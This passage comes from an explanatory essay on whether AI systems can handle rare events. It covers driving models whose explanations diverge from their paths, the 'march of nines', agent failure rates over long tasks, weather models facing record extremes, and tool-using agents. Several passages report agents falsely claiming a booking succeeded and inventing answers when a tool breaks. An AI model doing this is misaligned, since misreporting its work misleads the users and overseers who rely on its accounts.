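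An undated exchange in the newsletter Second Thoughts cites the *AI 2027* forecasters' own estimates that overall progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, and that AI's boost to AI research was only 17% of what they had expected by then. Scott Alexander, who also worked on *AI 2027*, names a possible obstacle in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*: AI might lack a good enough way to keep learning and remember what it has learned. That would matter for rare events, because a system that cannot retain a lesson has to work out how to handle the same surprise each time it occurs.

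### Whether the explanation drives the car

A driving model can write a sensible explanation and then follow a path largely unrelated to it. According to *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, some designs produce the text and the path from the same visual information without making the path depend on the text. NVIDIA's experiments show that the text and the path can become inconsistent with each other during training.

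| Rewards in reinforcement learning | Path error | Explanation grade (0–5) | Match between explanation and path (0–1) | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Good explanations | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Good explanations and matching paths | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| The same, plus safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Rewarding only good explanations improved the explanations, but the paths became slightly less accurate and matched the explanations less often. Penalising unsafe paths directly reduced close encounters the most.

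Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested the link between a model's written reasoning and its driving path by editing the text and leaving the images unchanged. Rewriting the decision in Alpamayo 1.5's explanation moved the path, on average, 19% as far as blanking the cameras did. The researchers conclude that the link is weak, but blanking the cameras is a demanding comparison because it shifted the end of the path by more than nine metres. The edit still shifted the end by about two metres, roughly the width of a car.

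Their other result is harder to dismiss. When Alpamayo 1.5's text said the car would go left or right, the path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. The measure may partly explain this, since a car that edges left on a road bending right can still end up on the right. But another model, AutoVLA, matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes from a different dataset. AutoVLA's text had little control over its path, however. Deleting the text or replacing it with filler generally changed the path more than changing its meaning did, so a match between words and actions does not show that the words caused the actions.

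A simulator experiment found a stronger effect. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) made Alpamayo 1.5's text describe a car ahead when the road was empty, and the simulated car travelled 20 metres less than usual over six seconds. They then put obstacles in the road. With the model's own text, the car stopped every time. When they made the text describe the road as clear, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three out of four, but it always stopped for a stationary car.

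The two studies' results may differ because of the images. Manalu and colleagues used real footage, whereas the other study used a simulator whose graphics Alpamayo had not trained on. Nguyen and colleagues think that unfamiliar images weaken the visual signal and so give the text more influence. If they are right, written reasoning matters most in unfamiliar scenes, where the transfer view depends on it, but errors in that reasoning are also most dangerous there.

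Training a model to drive can also damage the general knowledge it started with. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked models which things in a scene affected the car and what would happen if those things changed. The general model Cosmos-Reason-2 answered 71% correctly. Alpamayo 1.5, which the researchers treat as its driving counterpart, scored 37%, below the 46% expected from guessing. They counted unreadable answers as wrong, so some of the drop may reflect a lost ability to answer in the required format. Driving models also tended to give too much weight to conspicuous but irrelevant objects, such as a parked car. The damage is avoidable. OpenREAD, whose training rewarded correct answers separately from driving, scored only 2 points below the general model it was built on.

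General reasoning could still carry over to unseen events even if the explanatory text had no effect on the car's path. Learning to explain decisions might improve a network's understanding of a scene, and that understanding could guide the car directly. NVIDIA's comparison cannot distinguish this from an effect of the text itself, because its baseline had no explanations in training or on the road. A better test would be to train a model with explanations and then run it without them.

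Engineers would still lose a way to check why the car acted as it did. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) proposes taking the training explanations from the internal records of a rule-based planner, so that they describe what actually determined the path. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes monitoring for disagreement between the text and the path while the car drives.

### When the system sees the wrong scene

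Good reasoning does not help if it starts from a false description. On an empty suburban route in the simulator, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four attempts while generating text about speed bumps and animals that weren't there. Slowing down for an animal is sensible, so the error was in the model's description of the road. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the text with an instruction to accelerate, the car finished the route every time.

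When a pedestrian was in the model's lane and more than ten metres away, its text also failed to mention them about a quarter of the time. These rates show that perception and reasoning can fail separately, but they probably overstate the problem on real roads, because everything in the simulator looks unfamiliar, whereas a real flood appears among ordinary buildings, kerbs and cars.

The Waymo taxi that drove on into flood water had a different problem, because it had detected the water. A system with knowledge of what deep water does to a car might have stopped, but it would still have had to judge the depth.

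To respond correctly to an unfamiliar event, a system must perceive it, reason about it, and then act on its conclusion. Suppose a system perceives such events correctly 90% of the time, reasons correctly about 99% of those, and acts on 95% of its correct conclusions. It then responds correctly in about 85% of cases. Perfect reasoning would raise that by less than one percentage point, while perfect perception would raise it to 94%.

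## The case that reliability improves slowly, one field at a time

According to the gradual view, rare events slow improvements in reliability but don't limit how reliable a system can become. Developers can eventually deal with most of the events that a system mishandles, but finding and correcting rare failures takes years, and they have to repeat much of that work in each new field.

### The march of nines

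Andrej Karpathy formed this view while working on self-driving cars. Around 2014, a friend at Waymo got him a ride around Palo Alto in one of its cars. The ride was faultless, and he thought the technology was close to ready. In October 2025, he told Patel that self-driving was still "not even near done". He calls the stretch between a demonstration and a product a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, and each later nine takes the same amount of work. He guessed that Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there, or one every 20 to 30 months.

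Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, made a similar remark in January 2026 after NVIDIA presented its Alpamayo models. He said that getting to 99% is easy and that solving the long tail after that is very hard. Musk had a commercial reason to play down a competitor's progress, but Tesla had also spent years working on the long tail.

If each nine takes the same amount of work, W, then work w cuts the failure rate from f to f × 10^(−w/W). The rate never reaches zero, but enough work can bring it below any chosen level. This looks more hopeful than Hutter's power laws, under which each nine multiplies the data needed by 100 at α = 2 and by 1,000 at α = 1.5. Both rules can hold if data becomes easier to collect. A company whose data grows tenfold every two years would gain a nine every four years at α = 2 and every six years at α = 1.5.

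Karpathy's rule is his impression from one company, Tesla, and he wasn't even sure how many nines it had gained. The rule also describes how much work each nine takes rather than how long, so a company that works faster, perhaps because AI writes much of its code, would reach each nine sooner.

How reliable a product needs to be depends on how much harm a failure can do. Karpathy argued that serious software is like driving in this respect, since one security hole can expose millions of people's Social Security numbers. He made an exception for "vibe coding", in which someone lets an AI write a casual program without checking it closely. Patel contrasted Karpathy's comparison with the common explanation that self-driving cars took so long because mistakes on the road are unusually harmful.

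Progress in coding has since looked less gradual. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, a summary of a later interview, dates a turning point in coding agents to December 2025. Until then, the agents had been "kind of helpful" but needed watching. Willison (2026) places the jump in November 2025. Neither source gives a failure rate, and usefulness can jump even when reliability rises steadily. For example, once checking an agent's code takes less time than writing it by hand, many programmers have a reason to switch within months.

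### The capability-reliability gap

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, came to a similar rule by studying AI agents. In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan describe a *capability-reliability gap*, meaning that agents' average scores have risen quickly while their reliability has lagged behind. They base this on tests in which recent gains in capability brought only small improvements in reliability.

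Agents with the same average score can differ greatly in how useful they are. Suppose two agents each get 90% of travel bookings right. One fails only on trips that involve several airlines, and the other fails at random. A travel company could give the first agent all the single-airline trips and leave the rest to its staff. Staff would have to check every booking the second agent made, which might take as long as making the bookings themselves. The second agent would be much more useful if it could tell when it was likely to be wrong.

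Very high accuracy would make this difference unimportant, because even unpredictable failures are tolerable if they are rare enough. Rabanser and colleagues put the threshold for unsupervised, high-stakes work at 99.9% to 99.999%, and they don't think agents built on language models are on track to reach it.

Rabanser and colleagues also give a reason they could be wrong. If reliability kept rising in a straight line at its recent speed, agents would be perfectly reliable in about three years. They reject this projection because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. The choice of curve makes a large difference. A score that rose from 80% to 90% in one year would reach 100% a year later on a straight line. If the remaining failures instead halved each year, the score would be 95% after that year and would take almost six more to reach 99.9%. Rabanser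 and colleagues present the equal difficulty of each nine as an expectation, not a measurement, so it adds a second informed judgement to Karpathy's.

### Why the lessons come from use

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan accepts that AI can learn to handle edge cases without engineers writing a rule for each one. But he thinks it will often have to learn this by doing real tasks inside organisations. Reliability would then improve one field at a time, because developers would have to wait for unusual events to occur in each field and find customers willing to put up with the mistakes.

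This creates a circular problem, because agents need customers to become reliable, and many customers will wait until the agents are reliable. Developers can avoid this by starting with tasks where mistakes do little harm. Narayanan found that tools that research a subject and write a report were more useful than agents that shop online, because a report does not spend anyone's money. But experience with reports may do little to prepare an agent to use a shop's checkout page.

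This view differs from the transfer view mainly in how little it expects training to carry over to messier tasks. Cotra asks what would happen if training on games, code and simulated workplaces did carry over. Narayanan agrees that this would count against his speed limit, as would truly convincing simulations. He would also find it "super convincing" if a small team built an agent that could reliably shop or plan a wedding, even if it were too slow and expensive to sell, because he expects costs to fall. At the time, he had seen no sign that more computing power alone could produce such an agent.

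Cotra worries that AI companies could do most of this learning without the public seeing it. If they trained a flexible system through simulations and use by their own staff, it might already be robust when it reached other fields, and people outside the companies would have had little warning. For this to happen in driving or nursing, the system would have to learn about roads or hospital wards from experience inside an AI company.

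Slow adoption alone does not show that rare events are holding AI back, because even a perfectly reliable product can spread slowly if organisations take years to change how they work. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates the invention of AI methods, the development of products and their adoption, and argues that each has its own speed limit. Lack of reliability slows the second stage, product development.

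The two researchers now put more weight on this last stage. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI affects society. They describe self-driving cars as already safer than human drivers, so in their view the long effort in that field has succeeded. They treat the remaining resistance to the cars as an obstacle to progress.

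They still see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. Their evidence includes a trial in which frontier agents carried out AI research and wrote papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. Reviewers also reject many papers written by people, so the trial shows that the agents fell short of a professional standard but not by how much. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the trial with newer models. If the gradual view is right, scores on open-ended tasks should rise more slowly than scores on tasks that a computer can check.

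### A flight to Paris

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint article with several of the *AI 2027* forecasters, who expect much faster progress than they do. Both camps thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Yet they also agreed that they would not be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website.

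They compared a human travel agent, who might choose an inconvenient departure time but would not book a flight to London by accident, with an AI agent that might get lost on the website for no obvious reason, fail to book anything and then report that it had succeeded. They attributed such failures mainly to the difficulty of handling a long tail of errors, which can leave a system good on average but far worse than any person in the worst case. They expected AI to be useful where a person can check the work, but thought it might still be unfit for settings that demand high assurance.

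The *AI 2027* forecasters thought developers would plausibly fix such flaws within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected it to take much longer, partly because they disagree about what a fix requires. The forecasters expect automated AI research to produce systems that learn and adapt as well as the best people. Narayanan and Kapoor think building such systems would require feedback from the real world, which limits the pace.

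The agreement is weaker than a forecast of failure, since people can be unsurprised by an outcome they consider unlikely. But it shows that someone can expect AI to transform the world within a decade and still take the long tail seriously.

### How small error rates add up

Booking a flight takes many steps, and a low error rate per step can become a high one for the whole task. If each step independently succeeds with probability p, and any failure ruins the task, then a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.99, a 100-step task succeeds 37% of the time, as in the earlier table of nines, and a 1,000-step task only 0.004%. A 30-step booking would succeed 74% of the time. To complete that booking 99.9% of the time, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.997% of the time.

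The same formula makes progress look fast when measured by task length. The number of steps an agent can complete with a 50% chance of success is ln 0.5 / ln p, which is 69 at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999. Each extra nine in p therefore makes feasible tasks about ten times longer.

Real tasks don't divide neatly into equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used time instead and proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then falls exponentially with the task's length. If the agent succeeds half the time on tasks of length h, called its 50% time horizon, its success rate on a task of length t is 2^(−t/h). For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

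If h is the 50% horizon, the horizon for a higher success rate q is h × ln q / ln 0.5. That makes the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten. Ord compared the formula with results from the evaluation group METR, which had estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at 15 minutes. The formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which is within the margin of error.

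Ord's model also implies how long each extra nine of reliability would take. METR had found that 50% horizons were doubling every seven months. If all horizons doubled at that speed, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did, and each further nine would take two more years. That pace resembles Karpathy's estimate for Tesla, but the match is probably a coincidence because the tasks are so different. If horizons doubled every four months, each further nine would take about 13 months, so progress need not be slow even if every nine takes equal effort.

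### When agents repair their mistakes

One objection to this arithmetic is that an agent can make a mistake and still complete the task. Suppose an agent makes an error in 1% of its steps but notices and repairs 90% of those errors. Only 0.1% of steps then leave an uncorrected error, so reliability per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

A second check would add another nine of reliability if it caught 90% of the remaining errors, but it can't do that if it tends to miss the same errors as the first. An agent that confuses two airports when it books a ticket may confuse them again when it checks the booking. This is especially likely with unfamiliar events, because the gap in training that led to the mistake can also keep the check from catching it. Some errors also can't be undone, such as buying a ticket that the airline won't refund.

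If agents got better at avoiding or repairing errors during a task, their failure rate per minute should fall as the task went on. People's results seem to show this decline. In METR's data, people succeeded on about half of tasks lasting an hour and a half. If their failure rate were constant, their success rate would halve every hour and a half, falling to about 0.4% at 12 hours, but it was more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but noted that a mixture of stronger and weaker participants could produce the same pattern.

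In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant rate for AI agents too. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, was persuaded by a new analysis of METR's data that used a Weibull curve, in which the success rate is 2^(−(t/h)^k). At k = 1 the failure rate is constant, and below 1 it falls as the task goes on. The estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, the two models give very different results on short tasks:

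| Required success rate | Longest task at a constant failure rate (k = 1) | Longest task at a falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
| 99% | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 99.9% | 5 seconds | 0.07 seconds |

With a falling failure rate, this agent would succeed on 20% of four-hour tasks instead of 6%. But for the same 50% horizon, more of the failures come early, so the horizons at high success rates are shorter. Hardly any real task takes a person 0.07 seconds, so the last row extrapolates far beyond the data. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

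The failure rate may also only appear to fall because the averages mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose half of all tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 10 minutes, half are easy, with a half-life of 1,000 minutes, and the failure rate within each task is constant. The agent would succeed on 47% of 100-minute tasks and 44% of 200-minute tasks, because it fails almost all the hard ones at either length. Someone who saw only the averages would think that the agent rarely fails after the first 100 minutes. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that when the fitted shape is 1 or less, curves like METR's cannot rule out a constant or even rising failure rate within each task.

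Zhao instead suggests running the same task more than once, then comparing two separate attempts at a one-hour task with one attempt at a two-hour task. If the failure rate rises during a task, the second hour of the long task is riskier than a fresh first hour, so the agent should complete both short attempts more often than the long one. If the rate falls, the opposite should be true.

When Zhao applied this idea to METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling failure rate. In the older of two data releases, the five most capable models all showed signs of a rising rate. In the newer release, those signs disappeared when Zhao used only tasks with times from actual human attempts. The method also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. If longer tasks are harder for AI in ways that human time doesn't capture, the failure rate would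 seem to rise even if errors did not build up. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test agents on the same task at several lengths.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, ran a controlled experiment of this kind with nine older or smaller models. In one task, an agent had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting each link to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with four links, 87% of the time with eight and 13% of the time with 16. With a constant failure rate per link, it would have succeeded about 76% of the time with 16. The scores are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests only 15 trials per length, but the drop is too large to attribute to chance. Across the study's long tasks, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, and agents rarely recovered after an error. Shortening the record of earlier steps made the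 decline steeper.

These models are well behind today's best, and the ability to recover from mistakes has improved before. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers reviewed 63 failed runs, about half of them by an early version of GPT-4. They found that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes, while older ones repeated actions that didn't work. Agents still struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to seek out relevant information. An agent that writes code can run it and see an error message, but one that gives a customer an unwise discount may get no sign of the mistake.

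## How models perform on inputs outside their training range

Researchers can't test how a model handles something new unless they know what its training data lacked. Weather models are easier to test this way than commercial chatbots, whose developers often keep their data secret. Most weather models learn from ERA5, a public reconstruction of past weather, and researchers can check each forecast against what happened.

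An event can be new in several ways. It may lie beyond the training range, like a storm stronger than any in the data, or combine familiar things in a new way, like Koopman's road worker holding a stop sign. The rule that determines the right answer may also have changed (a concept shift). Experiments on weather models and AI agents suggest that models perform best on new events that work the same way as something in their training data, even if that happened somewhere else.

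### Deleting the strongest cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could predict the strongest cyclones after learning only from weaker ones. They used FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts the atmosphere in six-hour steps, using each prediction as the starting point for the next.

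Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres. The researchers took weather data for 1979 to 2015 and deleted every moment at which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. They trained FourCastNet from scratch on the rest and tested it on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, defining Category 5 as pressure below 970 hectopascals.

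A version of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones failed to predict how strong such storms would become. The pressures it forecast barely fell below 980 hectopascals. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in its training data, the model predicted that the storm would weaken. In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour in one day. A version trained on all the data predicted a Category 5 storm in almost every forecast, though about a day late. The version trained without strong cyclones never predicted a pressure below 980 hectopascals for Lee, and nothing in its output indicated that the forecast was wrong.

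Another version, trained with a random quarter of the data removed but all the strong cyclones kept, did about as well as the version trained on everything, so the problem was not caused by having less data. Standard tests did not reveal the problem, because the version trained without strong cyclones matched the others on global weather, cyclone paths and the strength of Category 1 and 2 storms.

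The researchers then removed strong cyclones in only one ocean, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic, from the training data. This time, the models correctly predicted that every tested storm in that ocean would strengthen, and they predicted pressures well below 970 hectopascals for many of them. They were still less accurate than the model trained on all the data, although the model trained without strong western Pacific cyclones matched it on 3 of the 13 storms there. Having fewer strong cyclones to learn from may explain part of the remaining gap.

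The training data always included storms from outside the tropics, which can have pressures as low as a Category 5 cyclone's. These didn't help the model forecast Category 5 cyclones, probably because storms outside the tropics get their energy in a different way and their winds are less closely tied to their pressure. By analogy, a self-driving car trained on floods in one city may recognise a flood in another, but a car trained only on puddles may not.

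### Dubai's record rainfall

In April 2024, the area around Dubai received about 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, nearly twice the maximum of 33 millimetres in the training data for that area. Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 millimetres five days in advance.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, considered two explanations. The models might have extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai, or learned from similar storms elsewhere that were at least as strong, a process the researchers call *translocation*. Translocation was possible because the storm was mostly a new combination of familiar conditions. Wind and humidity were each within the range recorded around Dubai, but together they carried more moisture north than ever before. Similar storms elsewhere in the northern hemisphere had already produced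 as much rain or more.

To test this, the researchers trained GraphCast further on data that left Dubai's own records unchanged but capped the rainfall in similar storms elsewhere at 30 millimetres. GraphCast's forecast for Dubai then fell to just over 30 millimetres, although it still predicted the pattern of winds and pressure correctly. Its original forecast therefore depended on what it had learned from other places.

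The experiment is weaker evidence that GraphCast cannot extrapolate, because the altered data still contained the heavy storms but gave false rainfall figures for them. GraphCast therefore learned that such storms never bring more than 30 millimetres of rain. A model with no data on heavy storms might have behaved differently. The cyclone experiment avoided this problem by deleting the storms from the data.

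GraphCast also underestimated rare events that were within its training range. In five of the heaviest similar storms from 2020 to 2023, it predicted peaks of 30 to 60 millimetres when more than 90 fell, even though its training data included a storm with 126 millimetres. One cause is blurring. Training penalises a model twice for predicting a downpour slightly out of place, once for rain that didn't fall and once for rain it missed, so a forecast that spreads the rain more thinly tends to score better. A third model, FuXi, predicted only about 25 millimetres for Dubai five days ahead but 44 one day ahead. Since 44 is above the previous local maximum, the researchers attribute most of the five-day shortfall to blurring rather than to the storm's rarity.

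### Record heat, cold and wind

Blurring is also central to a dispute about record-breaking weather. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared the AI models GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather with HRES, a leading European model that calculates the weather from physical equations. They collected every value in 2020 that broke the 1979–2017 record for its location and month. They found 162,751 such values for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. Each grid square and time counts separately, so one heatwave can supply many of these values.

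The AI models mostly beat HRES on ordinary weather, but HRES beat all of them on record-breaking weather at almost every forecast length. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit, while HRES's errors grew much less. The researchers concluded that the AI models have trouble extrapolating and expected newer models that forecast probabilities to have similar trouble.

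Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that this comparison was unfair. The AI models' training favours forecasts near the average of the possible outcomes. If temperatures of 38°C and 42°C are equally likely, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 40°C. That forecast is two degrees too low if a record 42°C follows, even if it was based on the correct probabilities. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather without averaging, so it can predict the extreme.

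An *ensemble* is a set of forecasts that shows a range of possible outcomes. In a test on heat in 2022, two AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, gave better probabilities of record heat three days ahead than the leading European physics-based ensemble, with squared errors 21% and 24% lower. Between 39% and 45% of the record temperatures were higher than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI ensembles. A simple statistical correction reduced the physics-based figure to between 9% and 16%, but the AI ensembles still gave better probabilities.

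The result depends partly on which data counts as the truth. Two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022 contain about 623,000 and 796,000 heat records, but only about 317,000 appear in both. The AI ensembles clearly did better on one reconstruction and had mixed results on the other. They also did better when checked against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, which neither AI model had trained on directly, with errors 7% to 10% lower three days ahead.

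Record heat is therefore no longer good evidence that AI forecasts extremes worse than physics-based models do. But Wessel and colleagues accept that AI models may still be unable to extrapolate. A record temperature in Siberia may be normal in Spain, so a model could predict it by applying what it learned from one region to another (translocation). The records were also defined relative to 1979–2017, so a model trained on later years may have learned from hotter days in the same place.

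Averaging may not explain all of the earlier result either. HRES had its largest lead over the AI models in short-range forecasts, where the possible outcomes differ least and averaging should matter least. Zhang and colleagues also repeated their comparison on cases where a forecast, rather than the actual weather, had exceeded the record, and HRES still did better.

### The 2025 and 2026 hurricane seasons

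Newer AI models have predicted hurricane paths very well. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted location more accurately than the European physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reported that errors in Google DeepMind's five-day path forecasts were up to 30% smaller than those of the US National Hurricane Center in the 2026 season up to 6 September.

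The result was similar for Hurricane Isaias, which struck Florida that October. Lowry (2026) reports in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* that DeepMind predicted the time of landfall three days ahead to within a few hours. The main European and American physics-based ensembles placed landfall at least a day too late and too far west.

A good forecast of a storm's path is weak evidence that a model can extrapolate, because the large-scale winds that steer cyclones are not rare. A version of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones predicted their paths about as well as the version trained on the full dataset. Isaias was also a Category 2 hurricane at landfall, well within the range of past storms.

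The strength of a cyclone is harder to predict. FGN underestimated peak winds in 2025, and the physics-based ensemble came closer. Google DeepMind has since reported better results with WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on both global weather data and a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026, *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*). The database includes wind speeds that the global data is too coarse to capture. For storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day wind speed forecasts had an average error 3.75 knots smaller than those of HAFS, a specialised American physics-based model.

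WeatherNext Cyclones also improved forecasts of rapid intensification, when winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day. One standard score divides correct warnings by the total of correct warnings, missed events and false alarms. The best earlier models scored just under 0.3 on this measure, and WeatherNext Cyclones scored 0.5.

Alet and colleagues think these results challenge the view that machine learning performs poorly on extremes. The results are also consistent with the deletion experiment, since the new model had more information about strong storms to learn from. Physics-based models remain useful. At longer range, WeatherNext Cyclones alone predicted storm strength less accurately than the average of models that forecasters already used, but adding it to that average reduced the error by about 6% overall.

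Developers can fix some errors in predicted storm strength without new knowledge of storms. Lowry reports that the European AI model predicted strength less accurately in 2025 than a simple forecast based on past averages. In August 2026, its developers introduced a correction to the finished forecasts that cut the error to a third in tests on the 2025 season. A correction that simple can only work if much of the error was consistent from storm to storm.

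### When written reasoning stops working

Language models often solve problems by writing out intermediate steps, known as a *chain of thought*. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) tests whether this works on unfamiliar problems. It uses models trained from scratch in DataAlchemy, an artificial environment where the researchers control all the training data.

The researchers tested models on problems that differed from the training data in task, length or format. An arithmetic equivalent would be training a model on two-step addition problems, then giving it multiplication, a five-step problem or the same problem laid out differently. They found that reasoning became unreliable outside the training distribution, and called it a "brittle mirage". They suggest that the models had learned to produce steps resembling those in their training data, which work only on problems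 similar to the ones they were trained on.

This shows that writing out steps does not by itself make a model generalize. It is weaker evidence about models trained on a large share of the world's text. For those models, a longer problem or an unusual format may not be new, and they can draw on knowledge that a model trained in an artificial environment could not have learned. Small networks don't always fail on new combinations either, as Cagnetta and colleagues' experiments with artificial grammars showed.

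Failures on longer inputs are hard to interpret even in a larger model. Qwen2.5-72B may have failed on the longer chains in Mittal's experiment because their length was unfamiliar, or because it had more chances to make a mistake that led to further errors.

### When an agent's tools change

Lv and colleagues studied agents built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. They trained it on 6,050 examples that involved using software tools to look up places and do calculations, then tested it on 880 others. One version learned by copying successful examples (supervised fine-tuning), and another learned by being rewarded for correct answers (reinforcement learning). Both were nearly perfect when the test conditions matched those in training.

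The researchers then changed users' requests, the tools, the messages the tools returned, or the whole subject area, for example from finding addresses to registering medical patients. Both versions handled simple changes of format. The reinforcement learning version also followed a new calculation rule when a tool's description gave one, while the fine-tuned version tended to go back to the old rule.

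Reversing the order in which the agent had to use two tools caused large drops in both. The instructions stated the new order, but the agents often acted as if the old one still applied. Each tool was familiar, so the test combined a changed rule with a new arrangement of known parts. A model can therefore fail even when the parts are familiar, if training has fixed the order in which it uses them.

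The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the fine-tuned version lost in three of the hardest tests, compared with an unchanged environment. The last column is for a version trained on examples that included deliberate disruptions, such as error messages and renamed tools.

| Change in the test | Before fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with disruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
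| A familiar tool's description now forbids its use | −29.8 | −50.4 | −4.1 |
| A message tells the agent to use a different tool | −8.5 | −45.3 | −5.3 |
| Two tools must be used in the opposite order | −8.5 | −28.0 | −9.8 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the agent more sensitive to all three changes. This may be partly because the original model was less accurate, so its accuracy had less room to fall. But the increased sensitivity resembles the loss of general knowledge that training on driving caused in some models.

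Both versions also had trouble recognising when a task had become impossible. When a necessary tool broke and had no substitute, the fine-tuned agent ignored the error and gave an answer anyway. The reinforcement learning agent usually noticed the error but still invented an answer. Lv and colleagues think this is because its training rewarded answers but never justified refusals.

Including disruptions in training raised the fine-tuned agent's rate of correct refusals from 0.2% to 99.6%, but training on one kind of disruption did not prepare it well for another. An agent trained only on unrecoverable errors reached 99.2% correct refusals but still lost 36.5 points when a message told it to use another tool. Training only on unexpected messages cut that loss to 3.2 points, but the agent then refused just 1.7% of impossible tasks. As in Koopman's billion-mile example, developers needed a separate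 fix for each problem, whereas a person might handle both by learning to read the message before carrying on.

Most of the changes in this study came with a description or message that explained them, whereas real changes, such as a car's tyres wearing down, often come without one. When a tool returned an empty result with no warning, both agents did worse, and they became less able to adapt as training went on.

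### From small models to frontier systems

The clearest experiments use small or old models, partly because training is expensive. Sun and colleagues had to train FourCastNet 25 times, and each run took about a week on four graphics processors, for a total of about 700 processor-days. They didn't retrain GraphCast from scratch for the Dubai study because that would have been far more expensive. Removing an event from a frontier language model's training data would be even harder, since descriptions of it might be scattered across millions of documents.

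The exact scores of these small models are a poor guide to how frontier systems perform. Qwen2.5-7B has far less general knowledge than the best current models, and newer weather models outperform FourCastNet. The results before and after fine-tuning also suggest that a weakness may come from narrow training rather than small size.

The pattern of successes and failures is more likely to carry over to frontier models. FourCastNet could predict strong cyclones in one ocean after learning from those in another, and a frontier model has learned from far more varied data. An event that is new to a driving log or a company's records may closely resemble something in the model's training data. This supports expecting models to transfer what they have learned to new combinations and to events that are unprecedented only locally. It gives less reason to expect success when an event is more extreme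 than anything similar in the data, or when a rule has changed without any sign.

FourCastNet had to predict each storm from patterns in its training data, whereas a frontier AI agent can also look up recent measurements or run a physics-based simulation, whose equations still apply to storms stronger than any on record. But the agent must first recognise that its own prediction may be unreliable, and the version of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones gave no such warning.

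## Whether ability in one field carries over to another

Broad training helps a frontier model with an unfamiliar event only if learning in one field improves its work in others. The transfer view depends on this, whereas according to the gradual view, developers will have to make most of the improvement in each field separately. The evidence comes from how models rank across many tests, and from experiments that train a model in one field and test it in another.

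### Why scores rise together

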